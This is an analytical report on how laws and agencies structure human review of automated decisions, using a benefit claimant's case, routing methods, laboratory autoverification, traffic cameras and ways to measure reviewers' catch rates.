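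The duty to corroborate is the most useful part of the law, because it makes employers look for facts that didn't come from the tool, as Allegheny's call workers could. Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore shows why a power to override is not enough. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it, but that power would not satisfy SB 947 if they never used it.

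But a manager's evaluation can count as corroboration, and the manager may have written it while looking at the same productivity figures. The penalties are also small, at most $500 per violation, and workers can't sue. They get notice only after the employer has used the system, and can then ask for a description of the data about them.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has explicitly covered rule-based systems since 2019. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, depending on how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system can decide alone at levels I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

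A month without housing benefit could count as a moderate and reversible impact, which would put Dana's case at level II, where no human reviewer is required. Level III seems more appropriate if she might be evicted, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself. The directive has the advantage that duties such as testing, monitoring and explaining decisions still apply when an official signs the decision. However, it is an instruction to departments and gives people no new right to sue.

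### Australia after Robodebt

Australia still has no general law on the subject. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in 2023, and the government consulted on a framework in late 2024.

Existing law treats automated decisions inconsistently. Under social security legislation, a decision made by an authorised computer program counts as the department head's own, and nobody has to review it first. Where no such provision applies, a computer-generated letter may not be a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer tried to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a debt. Most of the judges found there was no decision to enforce, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

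From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. This covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so an organisation can't avoid the requirement by adding a reviewer. But people get only a general description, with no right to a reviewer or to an explanation of their own case.

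### The rules compared

| Law | When it applies | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person affected can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a significant effect | Consider the relevant data and change the result | Human intervention, information about the logic and a way to contest |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same, where no person is meaningfully involved | Understand the system, consider the data and change the result (draft guidance) | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
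| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system has a high-risk use, whoever signs | Interpret, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system | An explanation and a complaint to a regulator |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output with other evidence, or reject it | Notice afterwards and a description of the data, but no right to sue |
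| Canada's directive | A federal system assists or replaces an official's judgement | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | An explanation and details of existing appeals |
| Australia | No general rule | No general requirement | Ordinary reviews and appeals |

### How a token reviewer removes protection

Laws that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Suppose Dana's agency proposes 400 suspensions a month. A proper ten-minute check of each would take about 67 hours. An official who spent 30 seconds on each would finish in less than three and a half hours, and the agency could describe all 400 as human decisions. If nobody challenged that description, the agency would no longer have to provide any of the Article 22C safeguards.

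A thirty-second review should fail the ICO's test, but Dana would find it hard to argue this. Her letter has an official's name on it and doesn't mention automation, because the agency believes it has no duty to disclose it. She would have to suspect that the review was a formality before she could claim the right to be told about the automation. SmarterArticles traces the idea of review as a formality to the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term "quasi-automation" for processes that include people only as rubber stamps.

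A strict test of meaningful review can encourage the agency to drop its reviewers and wait for complaints, at least in the UK, where full automation is now usually lawful. If 40 of the 400 people complained and each complaint took half an hour, the work would take 20 hours instead of 67. The people who complained would get a proper review only after losing their money, and the rest would get no review.

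A narrow trigger can still be defended, because someone whose case was carefully reviewed needs the other safeguards less, and a broad law can cover even simple spreadsheets. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's law in 2025 because it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The word "primarily" in the new version is a compromise, but an employer can still argue that the manager's opinion mattered more than the score.

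Lawmakers could instead make the right to an explanation and a reply depend on what the person stands to lose. The US Supreme Court did this in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, requiring a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off even though officials already reviewed each case. Under such a rule, an agency would gain nothing by having an official sign the decision, and Dana could explain her two paydays before the money stopped.

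## Which cases should go to a person?

Dana can explain her two paydays only if an official has time to listen. Suppose her agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and has enough staff to review 500 of them for ten minutes each. Spreading the same hours over all 10,000 would leave thirty seconds per case, so the agency has to choose which cases to review. Taking them in the order they arrive is usually a poor way to choose. The agency must also decide what happens to a case while it waits for review, and what happens to the 9,500 cases that no official will open.

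### Automatic approvals, human refusals

Under one-way automation, a system may grant something by itself, but only a person may refuse it or take it away. The agency spends its reviewers' time on decisions that can leave someone unable to pay rent, and accepts that it will wrongly approve some people.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, relies heavily on this design. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a system for electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need before they can fly to Canada. The system approves some of these applications outright, using rules written by officers. For visitor visas, the software can decide that a routine applicant is eligible, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* dates the visa system to 2018, when it covered only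 online applications from China and India. It has covered every country since January 2022. IRCC (2022) said that a similar tool for visitor records "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

An applicant the software doesn't approve can still lose out, because their file joins a slower queue and the officer who opens it may guess that it wasn't routine. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people whose applications IRCC refused or delayed for months often can't tell whether automated sorting played a part. For a benefit applicant with no other income, a three-month wait is close to a refusal. One-way automation protects people best when they already have the benefit and keep it while they wait.

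California applies the same idea to health insurance. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an insurer's software, may deny care there as medically unnecessary. But doctors also signed Cigna's denials, spending 1.2 seconds on each, so reserving refusals for a person achieves little if that person has no time to open the file.

One-way automation lets some wrong approvals through. In the earlier example of an earnings match, the rule passed 9,600 of 10,000 claims, and 150 of those were overpayments. If each was worth £200 a month, the agency would lose £30,000 a month without a check. Checking all 9,600 claims at ten minutes each would take 1,600 hours, or £40,000 at £25 an hour. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate would find 90 of the overpayments, worth £18,000, which is less than the check would cost. But if each overpayment would otherwise continue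 for a year, the 90 corrections would save £216,000, so an agency that pays people for years should check its approved claims occasionally. IRCC's list does not include how many automatic approvals turned out to be wrong, so it isn't enough to work out what the policy costs in Canada.

### Triggers for a fixed rule

A fixed rule does not measure how uncertain its result is. Dana's claim got the same flag as one from someone with a hidden second job. The agency can still write triggers, conditions that send a case to a person regardless of the rule's result.

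| Trigger | Example at Dana's agency | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A wage payment has no employer reference | It can't cover a fact that the form has no field for |
| Conflicting sources | The tax file shows two jobs and the claim shows one | Two sources that share a mistake will agree |
| A value outside the range the agency tested | Someone's monthly earnings double and then fall to zero | The agency has to know what its tests covered |
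| Irreversible or urgent consequences | The tenant is already facing eviction | The agency may not know about the eviction |
| A request from the person affected | Dana phones to explain her late wages | People who don't understand the letter won't phone |

HMRC's payroll check worked as a trigger for conflicting sources, because a current British wage contradicted the travel data. The trigger for irreversible consequences instead sends a case to a person because an error would be so damaging, even if it is unlikely.

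Of these triggers, only a request from the claimant can bring in a fact missing from every record, and only if the agency asks the claimant before it decides and makes replying easy. In Dana's case, texting the question "Were you paid twice in April?" might have been enough.

Triggers are easy to write, so agencies may add too many. If the triggers match half of all cases, the officials have only one minute for each. Before switching on a new trigger, an agency can run it over last year's cases to see how many it would have sent to officials and how many of those had been decided wrongly.

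### When the system produces a probability

Scored systems allow a more exact rule. Researchers call it the reject option, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea of a system that can decline to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Under Chow's rule, the system refers a case to a person when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a review:

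(1 − p) × C > R

Here p is the probability that the system's answer is right, C is the cost of a wrong answer and R is the cost of a review. If a wrong suspension costs £400 and a review costs £10, the system should refer any case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. That assumes reviewers always find the error. If they find 60% of errors, a review is worth less and the threshold rises to about 4.2%. At the same 60% rate, the threshold for a decision that costs £4,000 when wrong is about 0.4%, so an agency should set different thresholds for decisions with different error costs.

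The calculation works only if the score is a true probability, meaning that about 83% of the claims a model scores at 0.83 are overpayments. Developers call such scores calibrated, and many models produce raw scores that are not.

Chow's rule is based on how likely the system is to be wrong, but not on how accurate the reviewer is. A newer method, learning to defer, compares the two. In its simplest form, the system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a claimant has moved in with a partner, and officials get such cases right 60% of the time because they have only the same file. Referring the case would make a wrong decision more likely. On another claim the model's confidence is 90%, but officials are right 97% of the time because they can check with one call to the employer. That claim should go to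 an official even though the model's confidence is higher than in the first case.

Most early versions assumed that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the cases a person has already handled and keeps the number of referrals within a set range.

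Both methods were more accurate than older ones, but this was shown only with simulated reviewers. Zhang and colleagues programmed their reviewers to warm up and then tire, which gave an obvious advantage to a method designed to account for tiredness. Mou and colleagues based some of their reviewers on real people labelling pictures, which is more convincing. But their method needs prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right, and a benefit agency may not find out for a year, if at all.

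Experiments with real people support a simpler version. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 people to judge whether statements were true. An AI model, GPT-4o, supplied a calibrated probability for each one. When the model was confident, people did worse than if they had simply accepted its answer. When it put the chance at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers used these results to predict how accurate different arrangements would be:

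| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 75.1% |

The results of a second experiment, which tested the arrangements involving people, were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Sending the right cases to people mattered more than showing them the AI's estimate, which added only 0.3 points once the cases the AI was confident about were removed.

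Including people improved accuracy by less than two points, and that gain has since shrunk. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were members of the public who spent about 47 seconds on each statement and could look things up but had no one to call. The result is a reason not to refer cases to people who know nothing the system doesn't, but it is much weaker evidence about officials who can ask the claimant a question.

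The best field evidence comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every X-ray. In a trial of 105,934 women, an AI system first scored the X-rays of half the women. X-rays with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the normal method, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the X-rays went to a single reader and the reading work fell by 44.3%.

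The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the improvement can't be attributed to routing alone. The trial supports moving reviewers' time from low-risk to high-risk cases. It did not test leaving the low-risk cases to software, because every X-ray had at least one human reader.

### Errors that match no trigger

All these methods depend on a sign of trouble in the data. If the agency's software wrongly counts exempt sick pay, the case matches no trigger, because the tax file and the claim agree, no field is empty and the amounts are ordinary. Probabilities can miss errors for the same reason. Allegheny County's models treated the zeros from failed database queries as real, so the scores did not show that anything was missing.

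Learning from reviewers' corrections doesn't close the gap either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that improve their routing as they go, and points out that they get human feedback only on the cases they refer. A system that never refers claims with sick pay never gets a correction about sick pay, so it goes on passing those claims.

The agency therefore needs to send officials some unflagged cases, picked at random. Officials who choose for themselves will tend to pick cases that look odd, and the sick pay cases don't look odd. A random sample is worth having just to find unsuspected kinds of error, and it also lets the agency estimate how often the system is wrong.

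### How to spend 500 reviews

The agency's 10,000 daily decisions might fall into three groups. In this example, reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they review, whatever the group, and one wrong routine decision counts as one unit of harm.

| | Routine | Conflicting data | Irreversible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Share wrong | 1% | 20% | 10% |
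| Wrong decisions | 80 | 300 | 50 |
| Harm from each | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Total harm | 80 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented per review | 0.006 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Harm prevented by 500 reviews | 3 | 300 | 600 |

The harm prevented per review is the share of decisions that are wrong, multiplied by the harm from each error and by the catch rate. For irreversible decisions that is 0.10 × 20 × 0.6 = 1.2 units. The agency should review these first, and 500 such reviews would prevent 600 units of harm. A random sample of 500 decisions would contain about 400 routine ones, 75 with conflicting data and 25 irreversible ones, and reviewing them would prevent only about 77 units.

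A manager who counted corrections would choose to review cases with conflicting data, because 500 of those reviews correct 60 decisions, while 500 reviews of irreversible decisions correct 30. But the reviews of irreversible decisions prevent twice as much harm.

The ranking depends on estimates. If an irreversible error did less than 10 units of harm instead of 20, cases with conflicting data would come first. They would also come first if irreversible cases took more than twice as long to review, because the agency is allocating reviewers' time rather than a number of reviews.

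More staff would help, up to a point. With 2,000 reviews a day, the agency could cover both of the riskier groups and prevent 1,500 of the 2,580 units of harm. Another 8,000 reviews, enough to cover every routine decision, would prevent only 48 more. These extra reviews could easily do more harm than good, because reviewers who wrongly changed 1% of the correct routine decisions would add 79 errors while fixing 48.

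With only 500 reviews, all 1,500 decisions with conflicting data go unreviewed, and a fifth of them are wrong. The agency shouldn't let the software take money away in those cases just because nobody was free to review them. It could keep paying the claimants and write to them. Their replies would resolve many of the conflicts without using up a review.

By the table's figures, if the agency moves 50 reviews a day from irreversible decisions to a random sample of routine ones, it will prevent about 60 fewer units of harm, a tenth of the total. But it can then check whether the error rate for routine decisions is really 1%. At that rate, reviewers would correct about one routine decision every three days. If a fault in the rule had raised the rate to 10%, they would correct about three a day, and someone should notice within a week. Repairing the rule would then prevent 720 units of harm a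 day, more than the whole review team does.

### Laboratory results

Hospital laboratories routinely use this kind of routing. A specialist traditionally checks each blood result before the doctor receives it. With autoverification, software releases results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for the specialist.

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 of these tests a month. The software holds a result if any one of the following applies:

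- The analyser has given a wrong answer on a control sample whose true value the laboratory knows.
- The analyser reports a fault, such as a clot in the sample.
- The result is outside the range the analyser can measure, or outside limits the laboratory has set for automatic release.
- The value is dangerous enough that someone must contact the patient's doctor.
- Two results contradict each other. For example, direct bilirubin is a part of total bilirubin, so it can't be the larger of the two.
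- The result has changed too much since the patient's last test within 90 days.

The limit for that last rule, known as a delta check, is 1.96 × √2 × √(a² + w²), where a is the analyser's usual variation and w is the natural variation within one person. If a is 3% and w is 4%, the limit is about 13.9%. Two results from a stable patient would differ by more than this by chance about one time in 20. The hospital's limit was 5% for sodium, which the body keeps steady, and 61.6% for total bilirubin.

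The specialist also sees which rule caused the software to hold the result, unlike the Dutch officials who received risk scores without reasons. Once the software has held a result, it sends any repeat of that test to the specialist too, even if the new value looks normal.

The laboratory spent about six months validating the software. Staff entered invented results just inside and just outside each limit, then tested it on difficult real samples, including some spiked with interfering substances. The software next ran on about 1.3 million live results, recording which it would have released and why it would have held the others. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* likewise call for laboratories to test every rule and ensure that no patient's result goes out automatically during the tests. A benefit agency could also run a new rule for some months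 without letting it stop anyone's payments.

In the end the software released 71% of results but only 21% of tubes, because one tube often supplies several tests and a specialist still looks at the patient if even one result is held. If each result had an independent 71% chance of release, all the results from a five-test tube would be released only 18% of the time. Similarly, an agency that automates 71% of its checks may find that an official still has to review most people's files.

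The gain in speed was small. The typical wait fell by six minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones, and the share of late results fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. Çinpolat aimed to measure speed, so these figures don't show whether more or fewer wrong results reached doctors.

Small choices about limits have a large effect on the workload. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, on a blood test for diabetes, compared two versions of the delta check. One held the 1.2% of results that had changed by more than 8.5% of their previous value. The other held the 4.6% that had changed by more than 0.5 percentage points.

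Laboratories have two advantages over benefit agencies. They can test the analyser every day on a sample with a known answer, and a patient's sodium should be about the same as it was last month, whereas wages have no natural range. Even so, if a nurse swaps the labels on samples from two healthy patients, both sets of results may look normal and pass every rule.

### Traffic cameras

Queensland uses cameras and image recognition to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seat belt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024:

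| Stage | Number | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Checks by the camera company's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Checks by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines | 114,000 | |

This is one-way automation on a huge scale, since the software can clear a driver but can't fine one. The company's staff discard about 95% of the photographs it refers to them. The audit office says the high number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. Two revenue officials then look at each remaining case. Their review was more than a formality, since they turned down about 23,000 cases, or 17%, even though someone had already checked every one.

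The counts don't show how many fines were wrong, or how many offences the AI missed among the 205.7 million assessments that nobody at the company reviewed, although a missed offence doesn't harm the driver. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew. Queensland's transport department compares the AI's results with human assessments every week, but the audit office criticised the department for not having done a full ethical risk assessment.

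In New York, a similar human check failed. Cameras on the city's buses photograph vehicles that block bus lanes, and the city's transport department says a person reviews every violation. Yet in 2024 about 3,800 vehicles on two routes got tickets by mistake, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them had parked legally. Most of the others seem to have been in the bus lane, but the routes were still in a 60-day warning period, when drivers should not have had to pay. The camera company told OPB that the cause was "a configuration issue" and not the AI (*Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, 2025).

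A reviewer could not have found the mistake from a photograph taken during the warning period, because the vehicle was in the bus lane. The reviewer also needed to know when fines began. Adding a second reviewer, as Queensland does, would not have helped unless one of them knew that date.

The legally parked cars are harder to excuse. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. The department would not explain how its reviewers had missed such cases or say how many reviewers it had. Its bus, speed and red-light cameras together produce more than 40,000 violations a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 42 people working eight hours without a break.

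The city could have caught both mistakes early by better choosing which tickets to check closely. Both routes were new, so it had reason to have someone with the parking map and the start date check their first tickets more slowly. Repeated tickets could also have triggered a closer check. George Han received about ten for parking legally on East 79th Street, three of them on the same day.

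## How should review be run, and how can its effect be measured?

An agency has to run review so that reviewers notice errors, and it has to check whether they do. New York's mistaken bus-lane tickets show that sending a case to a reviewer is not enough. Researchers have tested some remedies for missed errors, mostly on online volunteers and doctors, while other remedies are based on common sense and a few bad cases.

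### Deciding before the system's answer appears

Reviewers who see the system's answer first tend to accept it. A common remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes reviewers think before they accept an answer. For example, the screen can hide the system's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, using 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing it.

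| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The overall share of right answers barely changed. People with the forcing designs had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The figures imply that they were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once.

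The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from them.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnosis. On findings radiologists usually agree on, those who made their own diagnosis first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average. The study was too small to confirm differences of this size.

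When the AI disagreed with the radiologists who decided first, they revised their answer only about 5% of the time. They had anchored on their own answer instead of the AI's. The AI alone was slightly more accurate than either group, so more revisions might have helped.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In forensic mental health, *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) still recommends a related procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, in which experts study the core evidence before they see information that might bias them. It argues that experts can't protect themselves from bias just by being aware of it. This claim fits the failure of warnings and training in the cockpit experiments, but it doesn't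 prove that the procedure works.

The trade-off is probably worth accepting for benefit suspensions, since wrongly stopping someone's money usually does more harm than letting an overpayment continue. The step might add a minute to each case.

If officials see only flagged claims, they know the system's answer before they open the file. The agency can mix in some unflagged claims, so that a claim's presence in the queue is weaker evidence against the claimant, but it would need to add many to hide the flag completely.

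### Evidence that is quick to check

Dana's reviewer can easily see the mistake if the screen shows two equal payments from the same school, on 2 April and 30 April, with none in March, but has nothing to check if it shows only "Earnings discrepancy: high". *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation that takes twenty minutes to verify will therefore do little to help a reviewer who has ten minutes for the case.

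The screen should also direct people to the right check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI programming agent. They were confident but missed faults that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. Similarly, a benefits official might add up Dana's wages again and confirm that they come to £1,800. Asking "Which weeks does each payment cover?" would be more useful.

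Developers have to build this screen separately for each rule, because each rule fails in a different way. Officials also need a link to the original records, because developers can leave information out of a summary.

Officials should give a reason whether they accept or reject the result. Otherwise, agreeing is quicker, as it is with the Home Office's immigration tool. The reason should be a fact, such as "the employer confirmed that both payments were for April", because an official can type "I agree" without reading anything. If each reason takes a minute to write, 400 cases a month would take less than seven hours.

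There is little direct evidence for this measure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely on AI less when they must consider why it might be wrong. But none of the three designs Buçinca and colleagues reported asked people to do that. The 2026 paper also warns that too much friction can tire people and lower their performance, which is a good reason to keep the form short.

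### Minutes, and a second pair of eyes

An agency should base its caseload limit on how long a competent check takes. To measure this, it could give experienced officials some cases with known answers and record how many errors they find after three, six and twelve minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did something similar with an AI model that checked financial drafts for a single wrong figure. The model caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. Results for people would be less regular, but they also can't catch an error in a record they have no time to open.

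Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, and recording a judgement and a reason takes another two. An official who reviews for five hours a day can then handle 25 cases. If the rule flags 60 a day, the agency can hire more officials, improve the rule or keep paying people while their cases wait. The limit should apply to the day's total and not to each case, so that an official can spend three minutes on an easy case and forty on a hard one.

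A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much staff time its review will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make their results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A second reader catches some of the errors that the first one misses. If two officials each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, they will catch 84% between them. In practice, people with the same training overlook the same things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.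 The gain from combining systems suggests choosing a second reader who works differently from the first, though 93% doesn't predict what two officials would catch, because the study used AI systems and more than two of them.

Having a second person read each case doubles the staff time and, if either reader can change the result, nearly doubles the number of wrongful changes. Agencies should therefore reserve second readings for the decisions that could do the most harm, and the second reader should decide without seeing the first reader's answer.

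### Practice, protection and repairs

Officials also need practice to keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate people who oversee AI agents, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and keep up their skills in the underlying work, but they do not test these measures. The evidence for training is stronger in airport security. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need repeated training to keep detecting threats well, and international rules require it. A benefits official could spend half a day a month, about 2% of their time, working from payslips without the software.

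Review should also be organized to limit boredom. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted a clear role, a sense that they were contributing and contact with other reviewers. They would rather look for the system's weak points and settle borderline grades than check every answer. An agency could give officials an hour a week to compare difficult cases, which would also help them spot patterns that don't show in a single file.

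Managers should protect officials who override the system. They should not rank officials by how often they disagree with it or set targets for agreement, which naviHealth reportedly did for nursing home stays. They should instead judge officials on cases where someone has established the right answer. This costs little money, but managers lose a convenient measure and will take longer to identify an official who overrides badly. The support for this approach comes from cases like naviHealth and the Polish job centres, where staff feared trouble with their supervisors, not from experiments.

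Overrides should also lead to repairs to the system. Allegheny's call workers corrected many bad scores, but the faulty database queries kept producing them. An agency can avoid this by giving each rule a named owner and sending that person every override with its reason. If three officials cancel flags in the same month because of late payrolls, the owner should have to change the rule or explain in writing why not. The owner should also search for earlier cases with the same fault, since the people affected may never have complained.

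HMRC made repairs of this kind before restarting its Child Benefit checks in 2026. For example, it began to leave out parents who had opted out of receiving the payments, and at first it excluded all Northern Ireland residents. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC later brought back those who had travelled to places other than Ireland, because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. Exceptions to a rule need as much testing as the rule itself. The land border had caused the problem here, so permanently excluding all of Northern Ireland would have been too broad.

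### Appeals can fit almost any error rate

Organisations often judge their decisions by how many survive an appeal, a measure that can reveal little when few are appealed. Private Medicare plans overturn about four in five of the denials that people appeal. They denied 7.7% of requests for treatment in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019 by KFF's count.

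That leaves roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between about 9%, if every unchallenged denial was right, and about 98%, if every one was wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Some of them have unusually strong cases, while others with equally strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill to fill in the form.

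The reversal rate can also fall when nothing has improved. Suppose Dana's agency makes 400 suspensions a month, of which 100 are wrong, and then lets people appeal by phone instead of by post.

| | Appeals by post | Appeals by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals | 40 | 150 |
| Successful appeals | 32 | 75 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong suspensions left uncorrected | 68 | 25 |

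A minister could present the drop from 80% to 50% as evidence of better decisions, although the agency makes as many mistakes as before. The phone line is an improvement, but only the last row shows it.

Override rates are also a poor measure of quality, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. They are most useful as a warning. If officials normally cancel 15% of the flags and suddenly cancel 40%, or 2%, somebody should check the case files.

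### Planting errors

An agency can measure the catch rate directly by putting cases with known mistakes into the queue. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. This gives screeners more targets to find and regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real bombs are rare. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

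*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. For the study, 51 screeners then rated 600 of the images for realism. About a third of the images looked wrong in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and other images showed a scene no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

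If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, the 88% figure will overstate the share of real guns they would find, though the ratings don't show by how much. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose because most of the images look realistic, but they did not compare screeners who had it with screeners who didn't.

Tests with planted errors can give much worse results. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct them adequately, which is a catch rate of 25–35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so reviewers' confidence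 is a poor substitute for a test. The study was small, but errors in nearly a quarter of the drafts should have kept the doctors alert, and they might miss even more in practice if errors are rarer.

The number of planted cases an agency needs depends on how precise an answer it wants:

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) ÷ m²

Here d is the expected catch rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For a catch rate of about 60% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.0025, or about 369 cases. A margin of ten points needs only 93. With 20 planted cases per official, the margin is about 21 points, so a monthly ranking of officials would mostly reflect luck.

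These figures assume that the planted errors resemble real ones. The safest approach is to copy old cases where an appeal or audit found a mistake, and change the names. The mix of errors also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, while Litvak's AI systems had particular trouble with omissions. A test with no omissions would have made those systems look better than they are.

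Litvak's benchmark also did not count false alarms, so a tool that flagged every sentence would have scored 100 out of 100. An agency should plant some cases that look odd but were decided correctly, such as a worker with two genuine jobs in different cities, and count how often officials change those decisions.

Someone also has to keep planted cases out of the payment system. If a proper check includes a phone call, a colleague has to answer as the claimant, because a test built only from files can't measure whether reviewers find facts that the files leave out. The agency should tell officials that it plants cases, but not which ones.

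### Deciding a random sample again

Planted cases measure what reviewers catch. They can't show how many wrong decisions the agency issues, because the agency chose how many errors to plant. To estimate that number, it needs a random sample of finished cases. An official who doesn't know the original outcome decides each case again from the beginning, contacting the claimant if necessary. If the two decisions differ, a third official decides which was right.

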